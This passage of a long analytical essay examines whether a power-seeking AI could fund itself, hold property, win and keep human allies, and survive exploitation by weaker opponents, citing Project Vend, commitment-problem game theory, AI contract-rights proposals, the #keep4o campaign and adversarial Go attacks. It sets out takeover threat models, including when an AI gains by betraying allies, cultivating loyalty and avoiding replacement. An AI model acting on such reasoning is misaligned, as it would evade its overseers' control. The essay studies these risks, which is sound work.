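Luna's shop tests whether an agent can cover its costs. Five months after the shop opened, its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. The reporter found nobody else in the shop on a sunny afternoon. One of the clerks said it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist.

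Part of this may be the fault of the plan rather than the model. Five months' rent is $37,500, close to the total fall in the balance if Luna has to pay it, and many people would struggle to make a profit from candles and art prints at that rent. But some of the errors were clearly the model's. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. At a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove (Willison, 2026).

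To operate independently, an AI would have to earn more than its computing costs. Until it could, each copy would need money from a person or from theft. The AI would also have to copy itself to new computers and keep running there. In controlled tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, success rates on the component skills of this self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time.

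### Keeping it

The experiments went worst when the AI had to defend its property. During a vote on a name for Claudius's chief executive, an employee claimed, with no evidence, that his whole department had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed him and soon announced that the colleague, Mihir, was now the real chief executive. Staff had to take the business back. An AI that held its property through a company could lose all of it this way, because whoever controls the company controls what it owns. According to Slashdot, another version of the shop went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

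A better model would probably not fall for these tricks. Anthropic attributes the failures largely to training models to be helpful, which a system with its own goals might resist. But an AI can also lose money or computing power without being fooled. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, and a cloud company can switch off a server. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, lost their access once OpenAI found out.

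A system with Bostrom's superpowers could reduce these risks by spreading copies of itself, hiring good lawyers through a company, and persuading officials to leave it alone. It would still depend on people or robots to maintain its hardware. Skill alone couldn't give it a legal right that courts would enforce against its owner. It would have to persuade legislators to grant one, which social manipulation might achieve, or become strong enough not to need courts.

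### Getting rich slowly and legally

An AI system could gain control of money and property without theft or concealment if people put it in charge of businesses. In September 2026 Andon Labs released a preview of Pion, an agent that can run a company with access to email, phone, banking and a browser. Petersson told a podcast that Andon Labs wants to automate every part of an organisation. If AI-run firms outperformed others, investors would put more money into them, and AI systems would manage a growing share of the economy without committing any crime that could raise the alarm. Anthropic's first report on Project Vend warned that more intelligent systems might have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

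Building wealth by running a firm would take time. A firm worth $1 million that earned 30% a year and reinvested everything would be worth about $190 million after 20 years. If its owners took half the profit each year, it would grow at 15% and be worth about $16 million. Competitors could also run their firms with the same models, which would make a 30% return hard to sustain.

The owners could also replace the AI manager at any time, and would probably do so just to get a better model. Anthropic did this with Claudius, moving it from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5 within a year. Saving for twenty years would help a system only if its successors shared its goals.

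However, a manager can have a lot of power without owning anything. The executives of large companies direct far more money than they possess, and most shareholders leave them to it while profits are good. An AI manager could likewise choose suppliers, buy computing power and pay for political lobbying in the company's name. The SFGate reporter complained that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. That approval is a real check in a shop that is losing money while its founders watch, but in a profitable firm that makes thousands of decisions a day, the people approving them would have little time to read them and little reason to refuse. The owners could still dismiss the AI, but they would need to notice that its choices were serving something other than their profits.

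## Could an AI win human allies and keep them?

Owners who find that an AI manager has been serving some other goal can dismiss it, unless enough influential people want it to stay. Bostrom's list includes social manipulation, which can get people to act for a system by giving them a false belief, for example that the parcel they are delivering contains printer parts. These people are not allies, because an ally knows who they are working for and roughly why, and expects something in return.

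An AI can do a lot with people it has deceived, but it has to keep up the deception for as long as it needs their help. Because these people don't know the goal, they can't improvise, so the AI has to foresee every difficulty itself. Allies who know the goal can improvise, recruit others and warn of trouble, but they can also give the plan away. If an AI has 20 allies, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is only about 36%.

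Rulers have put up with the risk of betrayal by their allies because they couldn't govern or fight alone. In August 1991 the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. It collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that rulers' dependence on other people spreads power through society, because soldiers, officials and workers can all refuse to cooperate.

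### The commitment problem

Suppose that an AI system asks an official for help and promises a reward afterwards.

| What happens | AI gets | Official gets |
|---|---|---|
| The official helps and the AI pays the reward | 2 | 2 |
| The official helps and the AI keeps the reward | 3 | −1 |
| The official refuses | 0 | 0 |

If an AI promises an official a reward for help and they deal with each other only once, the AI does better by keeping the reward after getting the help. The official can work this out and refuses, so both get nothing, although both would have preferred the deal. Greater intelligence doesn't help the AI here, because the official doubts its motives rather than its competence. The AI needs a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to expect it to keep even when it would gain by breaking it.

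Repetition can supply one. Suppose that the official keeps helping as long as the AI pays and never helps again if it cheats. Let δ be the weight that the AI gives to the next round compared with this one. If it always pays, its total is 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

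The weight δ combines the AI's patience with the chance of a next round. Even an AI that cares about the future as much as the present should cheat if there is a 70% chance that its maker will replace it before the official's next favour.

One-third is an easy threshold to meet, but it rises with the gain from cheating. If cheating brings in *T* instead of 3, δ must be at least 1 − 2/*T*, which is 0.9 when *T* is 20 and 0.998 when *T* is 1,000. An AI might therefore pay its helpers reliably for years and then cheat them once the gain was large enough.

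Control of the world would be the biggest prize, and an AI that won it would no longer need allies. If it had promised to make an official a governor in return for help, nothing would then hold it to the promise. If both can see which round of cooperation will be the last, the official won't help in that round whatever happens. The AI therefore loses nothing by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

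Potential allies could protect themselves by asking for payment in advance, or by keeping something the AI will still need. Power station workers have this kind of leverage over an AI that has no robots to replace them. The problem would also disappear if the AI really minded breaking its word. If cheating reduced the value of the outcome by 1.5 by its own standards, it would gain only 1.5 by keeping the reward, compared with 2 by paying. Karnofsky allowed for sincere promises when he discussed how AI systems might win people over, but the official would still need a way to tell a sincere AI from one that only sounds sincere.

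### The same problem between states

Political scientists have a similar puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things, so two rational states should both prefer to divide the stakes beforehand in the proportion they expect from a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail to reach such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to the deal.

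He illustrates the second reason with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other in the next round.

For states, the outcome depends on how much it helps to attack first. Let *p*_f be the chance that state A wins if it attacks, *p*_s its chance if the other side attacks, and *c*_A and *c*_B the two sides' costs of war as shares of the stakes. No peaceful division can hold by itself if

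$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B$$

Suppose that A and B would each lose a tenth of the stakes by going to war. If whichever side attacks first wins 55% of the time, any deal that gives A between 45% and 55% of the stakes is stable. If the first attacker wins 65% of the time, each side will attack unless it gets at least 55%, so no deal works. A company and an AI that wants to escape its control could easily be in this position, since the company can delete the AI if the company acts first, and the AI may be out of reach if the AI does.

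Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes, sometimes treated as a separate cause of war, are also a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for a holy city, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

An AI's allies might also have to worry about third parties. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem. A government that allied with a very capable AI might therefore provoke its rivals into attacking before it benefited from the alliance.

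### Why an AI's promises are hard to believe

An AI's goals can change without its consent. A system might sincerely promise something in March and no longer want to do it after its company retrains it in June. The same problem arises when a company replaces one model with another. A supplier who had a private understanding with the first model that ran Anthropic's office shop would have had to start again with the next.

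Copying is less clearly a disadvantage. A deal with one copy doesn't bind the others, which may never hear of it. But copies of the same model behave alike, so if one cheats, everyone who deals with the others has reason to worry. The AI would therefore lose much more than a person who cheats one customer. If it wanted people to trust all its copies, every copy would have to keep even its small promises.

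An AI can't rely on the law to enforce its deals either, since it can't make a binding contract. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that the AI's owner can also seize whatever it earns. The AI therefore risks betrayal as much as its allies do, because an official could take its payment and then report it to its company.

An AI secretly preparing a takeover would also find it hard to build a reputation for keeping its promises. A firm can refer new customers to satisfied old ones, but an AI that told potential accomplices about earlier ones would risk exposing its plan.

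### What could make them believable

Others can sometimes read a program's code, which gives software an advantage over people as a partner. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied what happens when two players submit computer programs to play for them and each program can read the other. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. His program for this game cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

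If both players submit this program, the programs match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than for mutual cooperation. So neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once. Tennenholtz proved that the same method, with a suitable punishment for whoever deviates, can produce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit them to.

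The match has to be exact, so one extra blank space in a program would end the cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a more forgiving program for the prisoner's dilemma. It has a small chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates the other program to see how it would be treated, and does the same. The chance of cooperating at once stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations has an average length of about 20. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs relying on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

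In the game between the AI and the official, only the AI needs to be readable because it acts last. If the official could check that the AI's program would deliver the reward, the official could safely help even if the two never dealt with each other again.

Language models are much harder to read than a program of a few lines, because people can't yet reliably interpret their weights. A digital fingerprint can prove that a model's weights haven't changed since last week, but not what the model will do or whether another system will make the payment decision. Readable code is therefore more likely to help AI systems trust one another than to help people trust them, at least if the systems learn to read weights before people do.

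People could instead test a model in 1,000 situations where it would gain by breaking a promise. If it never broke one, they could be about 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 0.3% of such tests. This is far more evidence than anyone has about a human business partner. But models can often recognise tests, and the promise an ally cares about most applies after the AI has defeated everyone who could punish it, a situation that testers can't stage convincingly.

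An AI could also guarantee the reward by having a lawyer hold the money until the official has done the job, or by locking cryptocurrency in a program that pays out automatically. These arrangements would work for money while courts and payment networks still functioned, but no guarantor could make the new ruler grant a promised governorship after a takeover.

### Letting AI systems make contracts

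As a partial solution, Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that once AI systems can outperform people at most economically valuable work, the law should let the systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, but the state laws against AI personhood take the opposite approach.

Salib and Goldstein start from a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and an AI whose goals differ from ours. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack.

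A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to sue in. A law against switching AI systems off wouldn't help either, they argue, because it would benefit the systems only at humans' expense, so the systems would expect humans to repeal it. Trade is different because both sides gain. In their model, each exchange, such as computing power for a vaccine, is worth 3 to each side. It is small enough for an ordinary court to enforce, and both sides can trade again afterward. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

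The model leaves out the weight that each side gives to the future. If that weight is too low, no number of exchanges is enough, although Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the weight given to each exchange relative to the one before it. That total exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, and at 0.99 it is 300. If the two sides traded every day, the AI would have to value the next year's trade at 80% or more of this year's. An AI that expected its company to replace it within months would value it less than that, so contract rights would need some protection against replacement to have the effect Salib and Goldstein want.

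Salib and Goldstein also discuss the objection that people will soon have nothing to sell. They answer with comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing either to plan ten repairs and carry them out with robots, or to do research worth $1,000. Each repair then costs it $100 in lost research, so it gains by hiring a technician for less than $100 a repair, even one who works far more slowly. The argument fails if the AI has so much computing power that the hour has no better use, or if it would rather have the energy and land that keep the technician alive. They accept that trade would not restrain a nearly all-powerful AI, but they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it stopped gaining from trade.

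Critics may object that making AI systems richer is a strange way to make them safer, since they could spend the money on weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI's ability to win a war matters less than whether it would gain more from war than from trade. They would also take the rights away from systems that used their wealth to become more dangerous. That threat works best on weak systems, because people must be able to enforce a court's orders.

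Peace might also come on poor terms for humans. In one example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each would expect 40% from fighting and should accept any peaceful share above that. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, it would expect about 90%, and humans could keep the peace only by accepting less than a tenth of all resources.

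Another objection is that the two sides will trade if it suits them and fight if it doesn't, regardless of the law. Salib and Goldstein answer that judges and companies do follow written law, and that an AI could also learn from a law what people intend. Even in their model with contract rights, mutual attack remains stable, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Each side therefore needs a reason to believe that the other has chosen peace.

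There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could expect to replace the other's labour.

### When takeover is a gamble

Contracts matter most to an AI that isn't sure it could win. Carlsmith observes that many arguments for AI risk assume a system that could take over very easily and in many ways. A weaker system faces real trade-offs. If success is worth *S* to it, failure *F*, and its best peaceful alternative *A*, it should try only if its chance of success *p* satisfies

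$$p > \frac{A - F}{S - F}$$

If the system values success at 100, failure at 0 and peaceful work at 40, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40%. If people offered a deal that raised the value of peace to 60, the threshold would rise to 60%. Lowering the value of failure to -50 would also raise the threshold to 60%, even without the better deal. But if the system is 99% certain to win, hardly any offer would dissuade it.

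Allies can raise *p* by bringing skills and access, but each one might also lower it by telling others what the AI is planning. An AI that needs a lot of human help might therefore prefer a deal, if it trusts people to keep their side of it.

### One ally at the top

An AI might need very few allies if it picked the right one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly about people using AI to seize power. They argue that a leader with enough capable AI systems could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal to cooperate has stopped earlier coups. They describe three ways this might happen: a leader openly makes the systems loyal to one person, somebody builds in a secret loyalty, or a few people keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

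These dangers concern human power, but an AI with its own goals could also benefit from them. A head of government could give the AI things it can't easily get alone, such as legal authority, access to weapons and permission to act. With the AI's help, the leader would need fewer human supporters, who might demand a share of power or change sides.

The commitment problem would then be at its worst. One reader replied to *AI-enabled coups* that someone staging such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. Once the leader has dismissed the soldiers, nobody is left to punish the AI for keeping power itself. A cautious leader would keep some human forces, which would also preserve some of the check that soldiers place on coups.

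However, a leader who thinks the AI is only a tool won't think it has made a promise it could break. Many rulers have trusted a bodyguard or general too much, and an AI that had served faithfully for years would look safer than either. Such a leader would be a dupe rather than an ally, and the AI would be using social manipulation, which is already on Bostrom's list.

### How people have treated AI partners

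The best-known test of AI as an ally used the game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate privately and then all move at once, free to break any agreement. In 2022 Meta published Cicero, which combined a language model with a planner that predicted the other players' moves. In 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

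Cicero's success owed a lot to tactics. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games of Diplomacy between Cicero and people, and reported in 2024 that it consistently outplayed them but was poor at persuasion and deception. Meta had designed Cicero to send messages that matched its planned moves, but Cicero could change its plan after making a promise. Its original opponents didn't know it was an AI, so those games don't show whether people would knowingly ally with one.

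Other experiments suggest that people would be more reluctant to cooperate with an AI. In a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against software. The software got more cooperation than human partners did when players thought it was human, but the advantage disappeared when they knew it was software. In a newer experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, 3,552 people played games that test trust, fairness and cooperation. They showed less of all three when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. The stakes in such games are small, and distrust might fade with experience, though in the 2019 study it didn't fade during the game.

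Negotiations between AI systems don't involve this reluctance. Vaccaro and colleagues reported in 2025 on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Agents with a warm manner reached agreement more often. An alliance also depends on keeping agreements, which is harder than reaching them, and the experiment didn't test whether agents would keep a promise that had come to work against their interests.

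Some people have taken an AI's side without making any deal with it. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. OpenAI (2026) says that some of these subscribers wanted more time to move their work to newer models and preferred the way GPT-4o talked to them. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

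The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the removal of GPT-4o the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". Supporters also wrote to the justice departments of California and Delaware. Their analysis, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, counted the reasons people gave online for keeping the model. The most common was a trusted relationship with it, given in 4,951 posts (36%). Another 18% said they had tried replacements that had not worked. According to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, the movement also made a submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance.

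The campaign to keep GPT-4o failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, enough for a protest but too few to change a company's plans. Developers could still reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own substitutes.

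These users knew that GPT-4o was an AI, and they weren't relying on a promise from it because they already had their reward in the conversations they enjoyed. An AI that people were fond of could therefore avoid much of the commitment problem, because its supporters would act out of loyalty and wouldn't need to trust it to reward them later. GPT-4o got this support without any known plan to seek it, so a system that tried to win affection might do much better, especially among people with more power than the average subscriber. Persuasion experiments also suggest that AI systems are good at changing people's minds.

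This kind of loyalty is to a particular model, though. The campaigners did not transfer their affection to GPT-5, which many resented as a poor replacement. A system that wanted to keep its allies would have to stop its company from replacing it, or at least from deleting it. A petition called *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI not to delete the model, noting that Anthropic had promised in late 2025 to preserve its models' weights. A model whose weights are preserved could run again one day, so it has a little more reason to care about its reputation, and its supporters have a little more reason to wait.

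## Can weaker opponents exploit a superhuman AI?

An AI system that couldn't win enough allies would have to defeat the people who opposed it. They might win even if it had Bostrom's superpowers, which would make it far better than them at strategy, hacking and persuasion. In the board game Go, people have repeatedly beaten programs that are stronger than any professional, by exploiting a weakness that several of the programs share.

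### Average and worst-case performance

Most tests of AI systems measure average performance across many ordinary problems or opponents. A system that is excellent on average can still have terrible worst-case performance, meaning its results against the opponent or input that suits it least.

Game theorists measure the worst case by exploitability. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

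$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau, \sigma) - v$$

Here σ is the player's strategy, *u*(τ, σ) is what an opponent using strategy τ wins on average, and *v* is what the opponent would win if both sides played perfectly.

Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This player breaks even against opponents who choose at random and comes out ahead against those who favour scissors. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, and so gains an average of 0.25 points a round. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.25.

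In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but it also gains nothing on average against an opponent who always plays scissors. To exploit opponents' mistakes, a player usually has to become exploitable too. An AI system trying to exploit its opponents would face the same trade-off.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many to calculate exactly how exploitable an AI is. Researchers instead train an attacker and count how often it beats the AI. This gives a lower limit on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

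### How to train an adversarial policy

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to exploit one opponent's weaknesses instead of playing well in general. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained two such policies against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned Go by playing about 57 million games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman above about 128 visits.

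They trained the attackers as follows:

1. Freeze KataGo, so that it plays the same way however often it loses.
2. Start the attacker from random values and let it play a weak, early version of KataGo.
3. Train the attacker only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. When the attacker looks ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
5. Once the attacker wins more than about half its games, switch to a stronger version of KataGo, and later let KataGo search more.

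The attackers could make only legal moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

### The attacks on KataGo

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

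A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, found a more serious weakness. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them with a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move before. In a game that a Go expert analysed, even someone who had played for a few months might have found the moves to save the ring.

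This "cyclic attack" also worked on the original KataGo, without the change to its passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but no realistic amount seems to be enough. With 10 million visits, it already needs more than an hour per move on expensive home computers. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games it had lost and gave it a billion visits on each, and it chose a losing move every time.

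The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the attacker, so no single scale of playing strength can rank them all.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

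People transferred the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, which was based on KataGo. He won even when he gave it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players later used the attack against programs including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

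### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, according to Wang and colleagues' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. But after they trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same version of KataGo searching with 4,096 visits.

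Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this defence would work with more time, and tried two others:

- **Known positions.** KataGo continued to train on positions taken from earlier attacks.
- **Repeated rounds.** The researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. *Beyond the Board* (2024) compares the process to the arms race in cybersecurity.
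- **A new type of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points to each other directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
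|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated rounds | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Repeated rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New type of network | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

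The last share is so high because the transformer program had relatively little training and the figure includes all the training of the original attacker. The extra training alone took less computing power than training the program did.

The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, was the only new kind of attack in the table. The other attackers used rings of different shapes, which people find about equally easy to defend against. KataGo evidently learned to avoid particular rings without learning the general idea behind them.

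The defences still made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. People also can't always copy such attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that one attack on the December 2023 version requires more precision the more KataGo searches. But the program that went through the nine rounds was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 version when both used 4,096 visits.

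Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original cyclic attack, this reduced the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they didn't train a new attacker against their network, which is the test the earlier defences failed.

Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo versions from May 2024 or earlier. The KataGo project released a very strong new network in April 2026, so the win rates of those attacks may not apply to it.

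### Other games

Go programs might be unusually easy to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an AI that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. Attackers trained against an early version of Solly won about 1 unit a round, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an AI trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all those trained against opponents.

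In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), attackers removed some of the moves available to the victim instead of playing against it. AI systems that had learned small poker games through self-play did badly when attacked this way and didn't recover with more training, and the attacks carried over from one system to another. Ordinary opponents don't win at poker this way, but people fighting an AI could do something similar by cutting its network connection or electricity.

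### Language models

Language models are open to far more kinds of attack than a Go program, because an attacker can write anything. A user may try to get an answer the company forbids, or a stranger may leave misleading instructions on a web page for an agent to read. Companies have made their models harder to manipulate, but people have still talked AI shopkeepers into giving away their stock.

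Training against an attacker that keeps improving seems to help. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI that learned to attack other language models while those models learned to resist it. The defenders became more robust to attacks held out of training, and ended up more robust than models trained against attackers that stayed the same. This is a better result than in Go, where defences failed against new attackers trained specifically to beat them. But the held-out attacks may have been an easier test, because they weren't necessarily designed to beat the finished models.

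A model that resists almost every attack can also lose to a persistent attacker. If each hostile message has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can close the account of a person who keeps trying, but an AI that had escaped its company would have to recognise and block such people itself.

### One weakness, many copies

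A defender has to deal with every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. In the nine rounds of training by Tseng and colleagues, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, but the defender still lost to the next attacker.

An exploitable weakness is worse in an AI that has been copied, because the copies share it. Suppose 1,000 identical copies each guard a different data centre, and somebody finds an attack that works on a copy 97% of the time. The attacker could expect to take about 970 of the data centres in a day. Human guards have different habits and suspicions, so a trick that fools one may fail on the next.

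An AI could try to protect itself by using many different models, and there is some evidence that this would help. The attacker that beat the latest KataGo did much worse against a very early version, and *GPT-Red* found that different language models had weaknesses of their own. However, cyclic attacks exploit a weakness shared by six Go programs from different developers and by the transformer program. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, which all these programs use. Models that look different may therefore share a weakness because they were trained in the same way.

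A large lead may not protect an AI either. KataGo started with nine extra stones, which would normally have guaranteed it a win, but it still lost because it failed to detect the danger.

### What the attackers needed

Weaker opponents of an AI seeking power would not have the advantages the Go researchers had. The cyclic attacker needed about a million games of practice, which would take about 2,700 years at one game a day. It also needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, and an AI seeking power would have good reason not to provide a copy of itself.

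Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until they trained a program to look for it.

But someone only has to find a weakness once. Pelrine didn't have to play a million games himself, because he could read the records of a program that had already played them. Opponents might also practise on an older or similar system, as Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero suggest. An AI that spread copies across many data centres would give its opponents more chances to seize one and practise on it. A government could supply the computing power. The cyclic attacker took 2,223 days of computing on one V100, an older data-centre chip, so 100 V100s could do the same computation in about three weeks.

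Opponents would also face an AI that could learn from their attacks, whereas the frozen KataGo kept making the same mistake. Training a program to resist a known attack takes little compute, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while the attacker is still searching for a weakness. An AI's copies could warn one another within seconds of the first successful attack.

But the AI can adapt only if it notices that something is wrong. KataGo's estimates did not show the danger until it was too late to save the game. An AI that learned from each defeat would be well protected against a long series of small attacks, but not against a single attack on something it couldn't do without. Its opponents would do best to keep their method secret until that attack.

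The AI could also look for its own weaknesses first, by training attackers against copies of itself. Methods like the one in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) would make this easier, because they search for situations in which a system does badly and don't require training an attacker. The nine rounds of training in Go were a version of this defence and still left weaknesses, but a system with far more computing power than its opponents could run many more rounds.

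### People are exploitable too

Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for robustness. A system is human-robust if it doesn't make disastrous mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. The other two standards measure how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker, and how quickly the system's results against an attacker improve as the system gets more computing time.

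The Go programs fail the first standard, but that doesn't give people the advantage overall, because they make many mistakes the programs never would. KataGo still beats almost everyone who doesn't know the trick. People also fall for frauds that have worked for centuries, and a superhuman manipulator would presumably find new ones.

People are harder to practise on than AIs, though. An attacker with a copy of an AI can keep it unchanged and fight the same battle against it a million times, which nobody can do with a human general. To exploit the general, an AI would have to learn from records of his behaviour or use tricks that work on most people.

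### An experiment to settle it

The Go experiments can't show whether the attackers won because superhuman systems always have such weaknesses or because this one was frozen and available for practice. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying whether the system is frozen and whether attackers can practice against it. It should use a contest with more possibilities than Go, such as defending a simulated computer network or negotiating with several rivals.

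Some teams of weaker opponents would get a private, frozen copy of a strong AI to practise on. The others would get only a fixed number of live games and see only what an outsider would see. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* uses similar conditions for poker, where an agent plays a set number of hands against an unknown opponent. The AI would stay the same in half of the live contests and update after every game in the other half. The researchers would then try each winning method on other copies and on differently trained systems. The same teams would also play human experts, with the same number of games to learn from.

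If teams that could only play live games against an updating AI beat it within a few dozen attempts, and the same method worked on its copies, a system with all six superpowers could still lose to much weaker opponents. If only teams with a private copy of the AI won, and only until it updated, the AI could protect itself mainly by keeping its weights secret, which is largely computer security and so part of the hacking superpower. If human experts lost sooner than the AI did, the AI would still have blind spots, but they would give people little advantage over it.

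## Would greater general intelligence bring the missing skills with it?

Anyone who adds a skill to Bostrom's list assumes that an AI system could excel at hacking and strategy but lack that skill. A more intelligent system might be better at everything, including the missing skill. If not, it might use its research ability to develop the skill, which is what Bostrom means by indirect reach.

### Deep and contingent worlds

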